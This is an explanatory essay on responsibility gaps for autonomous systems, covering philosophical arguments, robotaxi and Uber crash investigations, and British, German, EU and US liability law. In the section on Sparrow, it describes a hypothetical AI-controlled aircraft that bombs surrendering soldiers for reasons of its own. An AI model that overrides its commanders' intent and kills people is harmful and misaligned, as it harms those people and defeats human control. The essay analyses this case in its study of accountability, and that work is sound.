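The word "responsible" has several senses. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, separates three of them with the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube and releases a poison that kills her colleagues. If a fly got in her eye and made her stumble, she caused the deaths, but nobody should blame her. If she wanted her colleagues dead, she is morally responsible, and others may rightly blame or punish her. Either way, she has the responsibilities of her role, such as checking her tubes for cracks.

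Responsibility gaps concern moral responsibility, which a person usually bears for an outcome only if she had some control over it and knew, or was in a position to know, what her action might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds that she must have been free to choose, so people tend to excuse someone who acted under threat.

Ignorance is only sometimes an excuse. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* that people can fairly blame someone who took too little care to find out whether her actions would do harm. A manager who dismisses the claims handler without knowing that the handler's son was in hospital can't plead ignorance if she could have found out with one question.

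### Matthias and the learning lift

The philosopher Andreas Matthias brought the term "responsibility gap" into the debate about learning machines in 2004. His paper, *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary devices. If someone burns down her house with a candle, she is responsible, because everybody knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, its maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm because his signals take 20 minutes to arrive. People call that an accident and share the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance.

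Machines that learn don't fit this scheme so easily. Matthias imagined an office lift that learns by trial and error how to reduce waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift will improve in the long run, but it could not have predicted this delay. It also could not have prevented all such errors, because learning by trial and error involves making some. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child.

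With its unstated steps filled in, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can fairly hold someone responsible for a harm only if she could have foreseen it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. A learning machine will sometimes do harm that nobody who made or used it could have foreseen or prevented.
3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.
4. Existing ways of assigning responsibility cannot close this gap.
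5. It is a serious moral problem if nobody is responsible for such harm.
6. Society can't realistically give up learning machines.
7. So it has to find a new way to deal with the gap.

Premise 2 describes the lift better than it describes a robotaxi. Waymo trains and tests its software, then sends the same version to thousands of cars, so it can examine a fixed system before releasing it. Porter and colleagues worried that individual machines of the same design would learn different things in use, which would undermine the usual practice of approving a whole type after testing one example. Shared software largely avoids that problem. But engineers still can't predict how a trained network will respond to every possible scene, so a weaker form of the premise holds for robotaxis too.

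### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It does this for reasons of its own, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because it has malfunctioned or misread the scene. A human pilot who did the same would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who should be tried when an AI does it.

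Sparrow first considered the programmer. She would be to blame if she had been negligent, but she may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that she could not predict or control. He thought that blaming her would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate, because he accepted a risk when he sent the aircraft out. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts a similar risk, because a shell may land in the wrong place, but the shell doesn't choose its target. Sparrow argued that the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less fair it is to punish the officer for its choice.

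The remaining candidate is the machine, but Sparrow thought that punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would oblige people to make amends if it turned out to be innocent. No weapon in existence or in development came close to meeting that condition. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The philosopher Daniel Tigard has suggested that AI systems should bear the consequences of harmful behaviour and might learn from them. That would be useful, but it is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing it.

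Matthias thought society would have to live with learning machines, but Sparrow concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Sparrow argued that respect for an enemy requires someone to answer for the decision to kill him, and that an army without such a person treats its enemies like vermin. A firm that dismisses employees when nobody will answer for the decision shows the same disrespect in a much milder form.

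Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too young to be responsible for what they do. The Cambridge chapter uses the same comparison against him, since most people would blame the officer who gave a child a gun. However, giving a child a gun is already wrong, whereas a company that puts a robotaxi on the road may have done nothing wrong, particularly if the robotaxi is safer than the drivers it replaces. The comparison therefore leaves open whether someone who deploys a machine for good reasons is to blame when it does harm.

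### Four gaps and the desire to punish

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that people use the term "responsibility gap" for several different problems. The table lists their four gaps with new examples.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody whom others can fairly blame | A robotaxi injures a cyclist in a way that nobody could have predicted |
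| Moral accountability | Somebody who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A manager can't tell the handler how the program reached her score |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | A benefits office refuses a claim, and its software supplier won't disclose how the program works |
| Active responsibility | People who are willing and able to prevent harm | The engineers who adjust a scoring program think dismissals are the personnel office's concern |

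Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. The other responsibility gaps have different causes and can arise without machine learning. The software that locked Ibrahim Diallo out of his office used none, but for three weeks nobody could explain his dismissal to him.

Large organisations had similar trouble long before AI, because so many people contribute to one result. The Cambridge chapter discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One man had gone to sleep and left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and it was hard to work out how much each was to blame. In a true culpability gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody at fault. Many AI failures probably resemble the ferry case, and a company may find it convenient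 to describe them as gaps.

The philosopher John Danaher described a further problem in 2016, the *retribution gap*. When a machine does serious harm, people want to punish somebody, but there may be nobody who deserves it. Because this gap depends partly on what people feel, a sound argument that nobody is to blame won't necessarily close it, and an angry public may settle for a scapegoat.

### Control over deployment

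Premise 2 holds that nobody could have prevented the harm. Himmelreich (2019) rejects this for autonomous weapons. He denies the usual assumption that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. A commander can ensure that the weapon kills nobody by leaving it in its hangar. He also takes steps towards the broader view that superiors can be responsible because they are in command.

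The Cambridge chapter supports a similar conclusion with the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She couldn't control the car during the seizure, but she knew one might happen and drove anyway. The chapter concludes that people who knowingly take a risk are responsible for it, even if they can do nothing once things go wrong.

A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, an ethics centre, offers a good reply. Deciding to risk a bad outcome may not be enough to make someone morally responsible for it if the decision was justified and neither negligent nor reckless. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of a careful tourist who knows that criminals might attack her on holiday, but isn't responsible if they do. The example is rather weak, because the criminals are responsible and she put only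 herself at risk.

Suppose instead that the driver has had no seizure for ten years, takes her medicine, and has her doctor's permission to drive. Most people would pity her rather than blame her. She had as much control over whether to drive as before, but this time the risk was reasonable.

Himmelreich's argument therefore establishes that somebody made a decision that others can examine, but not that the decision was wrong. That is still useful because, although nobody at Waymo chose to drive past the cruisers in San Francisco, people there did choose to return to the freeways after the incidents in May, and one can ask what they knew at the time.

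Responsibility also depends on whose decision it was. In the Cambridge chapter, the most obvious culprit is the occupant of a self-driving car. That might be right for an owner who sends her car out in conditions it can't handle, but a robotaxi passenger knows no more about the software than a bus passenger knows about the brakes. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also argue that the user is answerable, because a machine has no right to act freely and can only borrow the right of the person whose goals it serves. If the user is whoever runs the system for their own purposes, this argument makes Waymo and the insurance office answerable, which is more plausible.

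Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does, which they call a "blank check". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that this is a form of scapegoating. The objection seems right about blame, since promising to accept guilt doesn't make someone guilty. But an executive who makes the promise takes on a duty to answer for the result and has strong reason to ask awkward questions before the machine goes into service.

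### Whether existing practices can cope

Tigard disputes premise 4. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, he thinks the way people assign responsibility for new technology is dynamic and flexible, and already deals with the supposed gap.

Two cases involving driverless cars partly support him. California suspended Cruise's permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and nobody first had to prove that an engineer had foreseen the accident. Waymo likewise had to explain its school bus fault to the federal regulator.

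Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that people who dismiss the problem in this way underestimate it. The responses to Cruise and Waymo depended on regulators who could demand information and take cars off the road. No such regulator oversees the scoring program that the handler's employer uses. Flexible practices can also adapt badly, so although people will always respond somehow to a harm, they may not respond fairly. An office might get used to blaming whichever junior officer signed the letter, or to saying that the system did it.

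### Whether a gap does any harm

Peter Königs doubts premise 5. According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, he argues that it is unclear when responsibility gaps occur and why they matter morally if they do.

The Cambridge chapter defends a similar view by considering the purposes of blame. One purpose is to prevent the same thing from happening again, but an engineer can sometimes do that by correcting the software. Another is to affirm that the victim mattered, but the chapter argues that people can do this in other ways, such as by holding a funeral for a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon.

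Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give several reasons to worry anyway. People who can count on an excuse have less incentive to be careful, and victims are less likely to be compensated. People may also feel helpless if they can never direct their anger at anyone who deserves it.

A technical repair also depends on someone wanting to make it. Michigan's unemployment system kept producing false accusations of fraud for about two years, although the victims presumably complained. A ceremony does not help the handler, who wants her job back or at least an explanation.

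Königs is probably right that a culpability gap alone can be tolerable. If a robotaxi injures a cyclist in a way nobody could have foreseen, and the company pays for his treatment, corrects the fault and explains it to him, he has received most of what blame could achieve. If nobody does those things, he is much worse off, because there is an accountability gap as well.

### A gap in control

According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp think the supposed responsibility gap is a *control gap*. They hold that every activity carries some risk and that society reasonably tolerates a certain amount. If a machine's risk stays below that level, any harm it does is an accident, and nobody needs to be responsible for it. If the risk exceeds that level, people have too little control over the machine, and the remedy is to make it safer rather than to look for somebody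 to blame.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller had made a similar argument in 2016. Bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame, and people accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller wanted designers to keep failures as rare as technically feasible, and to limit both the total danger and the danger to each individual.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply with the example of an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues. If she does something morally wrong, her good record doesn't make it an accident. The reply works for a human wrongdoer, but a machine isn't one, and its low failure rate is quite good evidence that the people behind it did their job.

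Deciding which risk to measure is a more serious difficulty. Waymo's cars have far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers, so they would probably pass a test based on all their driving, but they might fail one based only on closed freeway lanes. A road worker could reasonably object if the company offset the danger to her against the lives it saved at junctions.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to leaving this to engineers, who may honestly believe they did everything one could expect while the public disagrees. They note that courts judging medical negligence have moved away from relying only on what other doctors consider acceptable. Bridges have long-established standards of care, but people are still arguing about what the standards for AI should be.

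The control-gap view is also harder to apply to dismissals. Two fair-minded managers may disagree about whether dismissing the handler would be a mistake, so the office can't easily calculate a rate of mistaken dismissals and compare it with a limit.

### Failures that people can foresee only in general

A developer may be unable to foresee a particular failure in a case it has not provided for, but still know that some such failure will occur. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of odd scene that a company has not provided for, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing an accident this year. The company can truthfully say that any one of them was very unlikely to cause an accident. But if the chances are independent, the probability of at least one accident is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent.

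Matthias considered this kind of knowledge and dismissed it. He wrote in a footnote that even if 97 per cent of lifts perform almost perfectly, that statistic does not rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them. But in another footnote he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning.

The Cambridge chapter gives general knowledge more weight. A user can't predict when or where a self-driving car will crash, but she can know that it might hit a cyclist, and she has a duty to consider such risks. The chapter accepts that a responsibility gap remains if the consequences really are unforeseeable.

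How foreseeable a failure was depends partly on how one describes it. It was practically impossible to predict that the car would try to overtake two weaving cruisers on Interstate 280. But by November 2026 it was easy to predict that the car would drive somewhere that police or road crews were keeping clear, because Waymo's cars had done that in April and May. A company will tend to prefer the narrow description and an injured person the broad one. A fair way to choose might be to ask whether a competent engineer who had learned from the earlier failures could have built a safeguard then that would have covered the new case.

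Experience also changes what people should foresee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released one of the first computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The worm spread much faster than he had expected. His failure to foresee this may have been some excuse at the time, but it wouldn't be one now. Similarly, Waymo had a better excuse for its first school bus incident than for those that happened after its fix.

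A case can also be easy to foresee and still be left unspecified. Everybody knows that employees' children fall ill. If nobody at the insurance office considered this when the program went into use, the omission was careless, and no responsibility gap arises.

For failures that really were foreseeable only in general, one can argue as follows:

1. To blame someone for a particular harm, others must show that she chose badly given what she knew or should have known.
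2. Knowing that an activity will harm somebody eventually doesn't by itself make it wrong to go ahead. Otherwise nobody could run a hospital or a bus service.
3. So general foresight is not enough for blame.
4. But someone who knowingly exposes other people to a risk owes them reasonable precautions, help if they come to harm, and an explanation.
5. If she neglects these duties, people can blame her for that, even if she could not have foreseen the particular case.

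General foresight therefore supports duties to prepare, repair and answer. Porter and colleagues draw a related distinction between *prospective* responsibility, a duty to bring about something such as safety, and *retrospective* responsibility for what has already happened. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter's later doctoral thesis (2021), examines cases of this kind.

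For a robotaxi company, preparing includes ensuring its cars can stop safely when their software is uncertain, and looking for failures before anyone reports them. Repairing means compensating injured people as well as correcting the software. Answering means having someone with authority explain what happened and respond to questions. For an employer, it also means letting the handler challenge her dismissal and reversing it if she is right.

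A failure to prepare can be extremely serious, though a victim's family may find it an inadequate explanation for a death. If Spencer Soper's sources were right, Amazon knew that some drivers would lose their income unjustly and declined to pay for a precaution. That would be a good reason to blame the company, even if it didn't predict Stephen Normandin's locked gates.

Premise 4 could also burden people who had little choice. A junior engineer may know that her company's product will hurt somebody but have no power to delay it. The duties fall mainly on those who decide whether to deploy the system and benefit from it, although an engineer who discovers a fault should at least report it.

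### Tracking and tracing

Some philosophers would rather design systems so that responsibility gaps don't arise. During the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and governments began to demand "meaningful human control", often without defining it precisely. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in 2018, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci apply it to their four gaps. The definition covers the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations, and has two conditions.

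*Tracking* requires the arrangement to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The insurance office's scoring program fails this test. The office's managers would see a child's hospital stay as a reason for patience, but the program lowers the score anyway.

*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can and can't do. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for its behaviour, and be able to act accordingly. This requirement isn't met if the engineers know the system's weaknesses while the managers feel responsible for the staff.

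Neither condition requires somebody to steer the machine. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that a driverless car could be under meaningful human control without supervision if it kept to its own lane, with signs it could read and fairly predictable traffic. Conversely, a person who can switch a machine off may have very little meaningful control over it, as when an officer can stop all dismissals but can't tell which ones are wrong.

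They illustrate the idea with an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensing system had failed, and the operator on board did not intervene. The legal process focused on the operator because she could have stopped the car. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point to earlier decisions. Uber chose to test features on public roads before they were safe, and the state authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. The researchers think the company and the authorities both deserve some of the blame and owe the victim's family an explanation.

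Tracking is less helpful where reasons conflict. The director wants claims closed, the handler wants time with her son, and her colleagues want less work. A program can't follow all of these reasons, and the theory doesn't determine how much each should count. Tracing also requires a lot of one person, since perhaps nobody fully understands a large trained network. But someone can still know which situations it has failed in and refuse to use it there.

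### The remote agent in Austin

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for cases like the Uber operator's. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

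The remote agent in Michigan who answered "No" to the question about the school bus could easily end up in that position. The agent appears to meet both conditions for responsibility, having known what a school bus is and been free to answer "Yes". Blame would be fair if the agent had a clear view of the flashing lights and enough time to look, but much less fair if the picture was poor or the company expected an answer within a few seconds.

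The car itself did well on tracking until the procedure let one wrong answer override it. Tracing leads to whoever approved that procedure. Waymo had filed a recall over school buses the month before, so people at the company knew that its cars had trouble with them and that a mistake could kill a child. Their responsibility doesn't cancel the agent's, because a careless answer and a procedure that depends too much on one answer can both be faults.

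*Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from the US defence institute DKI APCSS, argues that AI can make accountability in war clearer, because a machine may record which information it considered and which options it rejected. Human decisions made under stress have always been hard to reconstruct. The paper argues that the real ethical problem is that machines may not be predictable enough.

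The Austin incident supports the claim about records, since investigators could recover the car's exact question and the agent's one-word reply. But such records can also strengthen a moral crumple zone. A log shows the exact second when the agent answered "No", while the decision to accept one answer without a check may be recorded only in the minutes of a meeting, if at all. An investigator who relies on the log alone will trace the failure only to the agent. And if nobody could have foreseen a failure, even a complete record won't show that anyone was to blame, although it will help the company to explain and correct the failure.

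### The manager who signs the letter

Suppose the program recommends dismissing the handler, and a personnel officer signs the letter. She has one minute for each letter and sees only the scores. When a newspaper reports the handler's story, the firm replies that a human made the final decision. The officer has become a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a system's failure despite having little control over it. She couldn't have found out about the hospital in a minute, and the director who set the timetable knew or should have known that.

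She bears some of the blame, because she knew she was approving dismissals she had not examined and could have told the director so. How much one can expect of her depends on what she stood to lose. It is fair to expect her to raise the problem, but harder to demand that she risk her job every month.

The case is different when a manager has the whole file, time to read it and the power to stop the letter. If she signs without reading the file or telephoning the handler, she is to blame for the result, and the program's recommendation is no defence. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (2023) notes the temptation to blame either the institution that uses such a system or the programmers who wrote it. Here the programmers may have done nothing wrong, particularly if they told the firm that the score did not account for the reasons for an absence.

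Under California's SB 947, the notice of dismissal would have to name somebody the handler can contact. That person can answer to her for the decision if they can reopen the case, but not if they can only repeat the score and listen to her complaint.

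## Who answers in law when an automated system fails in a case nobody specified

Somebody has to bear the cost of a harm even if nobody deserves blame for it. Unless the law intervenes, that is the injured person. Courts and legislators can move the cost to someone else by imposing *liability*, a legal duty to pay compensation or accept a penalty. They sometimes impose it on people who did nothing morally wrong.

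### Fault, negligence and strict liability

In criminal law, a prosecutor usually has to prove that the accused did something harmful with a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to injure or a conscious disregard of serious danger. Some crimes, such as negligent homicide, require only a gross failure to notice the danger. Software has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the accused has to be a person or a company.

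*Negligence* is the usual basis for compensation. A person is liable if she owed somebody reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. A safeguard that removes a 1 per cent chance of a robotaxi causing $10 million of harm is therefore worth $100,000. A company that won't install it for $50,000 is negligent, but probably not if the price is $150,000.

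Under *strict liability*, the second company pays as well. The injured person has to prove that the company's activity or product harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. Many legal systems apply this rule to dangerous animals and defective products. An employer is similarly liable for wrongs its employees commit at work, even if it took every care.

The law can therefore require a careful company to pay for harm even when blaming it would be unjust. This need not be unfair, because the company chose the activity, profits from it and can spread the cost over millions of customers. Negligence can also cover accidents that nobody could have predicted. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were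 foreseeable, even if the explosion was not. The same reasoning would apply to a robotaxi company that failed to foresee an unusual scene.

One objection to strict liability is that it could discourage companies from deploying machines that are safer than people. Suppose human drivers would injure ten people a year on some route, seven of them through carelessness, and robotaxis would injure eight. The robotaxis would be safer, but their company would pay for all eight injuries, while the drivers would have paid only for the seven they caused carelessly. The problem disappears if the robotaxis injure only three people. Strict liability is therefore easiest to defend for machines that are much safer than people.

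### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

On the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with an operator behind the wheel. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

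| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
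| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. She was walking steadily across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects. A driver who couldn't tell whether the shape ahead was a cyclist or a pedestrian would still have seen that it was crossing.

The software also relied on assumptions about where things were heading. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it assigned a bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane, but it assigned no such goal to pedestrians who were not near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted Herzberg's path from her movement if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

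The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and it gave the operator no warning during that second. By then a crash was unavoidable, and the system was designed not to brake hard if that would only reduce the severity of a crash. The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking so the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

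Uber's software had no provision for people who cross away from crosswalks, but the company knew about them. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, its operators had met such pedestrians, and operator training covered them. Uber relied on the operator to deal with what the software could not.

### Who answered for the crash

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

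It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and also criticised Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, but Uber had cut the crew from two operators to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely watched the cars' recordings of operators.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a second phone while the show played on the first. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because having only one person in the car made a crash "not a question of if but when".

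Uber faced no criminal charge. The local prosecutors had worked with the company, so they passed the decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county. In a letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and gave no reasons. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

The difference in treatment can be defended, because Vasquez's failure was plain and on video, whereas Uber's consisted of many decisions by many people, perhaps none of them criminal alone. But a company can be negligent without committing a crime. A second operator or regular checks of the videos would have cost little compared with the harm of a death, so the family probably had a strong claim for compensation. The family settled, so no court ruled on it. They couldn't have relied on the NTSB's report at a trial, because federal law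 bars its use in claims for damages. The agency investigates to prevent accidents and does not assign blame.

### Britain and Germany name someone in advance

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles in advance who answers in law if a self-driving car goes wrong. Every approved self-driving car must have an *authorised self-driving entity*. The law firm Slaughter and May says this may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act* says the entity is responsible for the way the vehicle drives.

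A person who sits at the controls while the car drives itself is the *user-in-charge*. If the car runs a red light, she has committed no offence. She loses this immunity if the car asks her to take over and she doesn't do so within the time allowed. She remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

Under this rule, someone in Vasquez's seat in a fully approved car would have had a good defence, because an alert 0.2 seconds before impact leaves no time to take over. Vasquez would have had no defence under the rule, because she was in a test car and her job was to watch the road.

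The entity doesn't automatically commit a crime when its car causes an unforeseen accident, but it does if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should disclose. The regulator can also fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The Act therefore punishes concealment more readily than failure to foresee, which seems right for cases nobody specified.

An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, requires the insurer to compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to understand the software or prove that it was defective.

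The 2024 Act also requires vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" (quoted in 39 Essex Chambers, *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*), which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. Much of the Act is not yet in force. Carrilho, writing on the website Net Zero Compare in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation.

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow cars without drivers in approved areas. Each car must have a *technical supervisor*, a person who can remotely switch off the driving system and approve manoeuvres, but who doesn't have to watch constantly. If the car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information needed to judge it. The car must also refuse an instruction that would endanger people.

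Under this procedure, a supervisor who approves a manoeuvre at least knows what she is approving, whereas Waymo's agent in the Austin school bus incident only answered a question about the bus's signals. But the procedure still works only if the car detects that it needs approval.

The car's registered keeper is strictly liable for injuries, up to €10 million for a single accident. The keeper's insurance must also cover the supervisor, who is personally liable only if she was careless. This keeps one wrong answer from ruining a low-paid employee financially, though it wouldn't protect her from prosecution.

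### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new directive counts software as a product, whether it is built into a car or runs on a remote server. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

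A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the Tempe crash had happened under these rules, the family could have argued that people are entitled to expect a car to brake for someone walking across the road, without having to find the engineer who forgot about pedestrians away from crosswalks. The manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise after sale through updates or learning under its control, so a fault like the one Waymo introduced with its August 2025 software could count as a defect.

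Proof is often the main obstacle, because the company has the data. The directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and the court must presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

A company can still escape liability by proving that no scientific or technical knowledge available at the time could have revealed the defect. Showing that the company itself didn't know is not enough. This defence could reopen the gap in liability for unspecified cases, although countries may restrict it. A developer might argue that nobody could have discovered how a trained network would respond to one strange scene. The victim could answer that the defect was the lack of a safe response to scenes the network could not identify,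 and that any competent engineer could have discovered it.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for people who sue over somebody's carelessness with AI. It would have helped them obtain evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, made courts presume that the carelessness had led to the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These claims now depend mainly on each country's own law. The withdrawal matters more for employment than for road accidents, because the Product Liability Directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not a lost salary.

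### Police notices for cars without drivers

Someone must be legally responsible for a traffic offence even if nobody is hurt. Until July 2026, police in California could not ticket a driverless car for a moving violation, because the traffic law applied to human drivers. AutoSpies describes an officer in San Bruno who watched a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and could not issue a ticket.

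Officers in California can now give the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the officer may tell the car's remote operator about the notice, and either leaves it with the registration papers or gives it to an employee who comes to the scene. The manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks the incident as dangerous. A manufacturer that doesn't forward its notices can lose its permit.

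The notice carries no fine. Wheelfront, a motoring website, compares it to a formal complaint and says critics wanted more. But a fine of a few hundred dollars would make no difference to Alphabet. The Washington Times (2026) quotes the DMV as saying it will investigate each notice and may restrict or revoke a permit if the company can't correct the problem. That is a much larger threat than a fine, and a series of notices could reveal a fault that looks like bad luck in any single case. The threat depends on whether the DMV is willing to act, as it was when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November.

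### The verdict against Tesla

In the United States, a jury often divides responsibility between a driver and a manufacturer. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes the most prominent recent case. In April 2019 George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

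McGee had to supervise Autopilot and was obviously careless, so Tesla could blame him. But in August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

Tesla appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs say that the company misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

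The two positions are compatible to some extent. McGee may have been reckless partly because he trusted the system too much, and a company that encourages such trust can reasonably bear some of the cost. Tesla's best reply is that drivers look for dropped phones in ordinary cars too, so the jury needed evidence that Autopilot had made a difference.

The size of the award is also in dispute. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensation. With compensation at $42.6 million, that limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. Two groups with a financial interest in the question also disagree about the verdict. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects that it would expand the law by requiring carmakers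 to adopt non-standard features. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages innovation by rewarding safer products.

### Why dismissal leaves a smaller gap

It is clearer who answers for an automated dismissal. The dismissal ends a contract between the handler and the insurance office, so it is the office's act whether a manager, a consultant or a program produced the letter. Where the law requires a fair reason, the office can't meet that requirement by saying that the software chose her. Saying that nobody had considered employees with children in hospital doesn't help the office either, because the court judges the dismissal itself.

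In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay him just over C$800.

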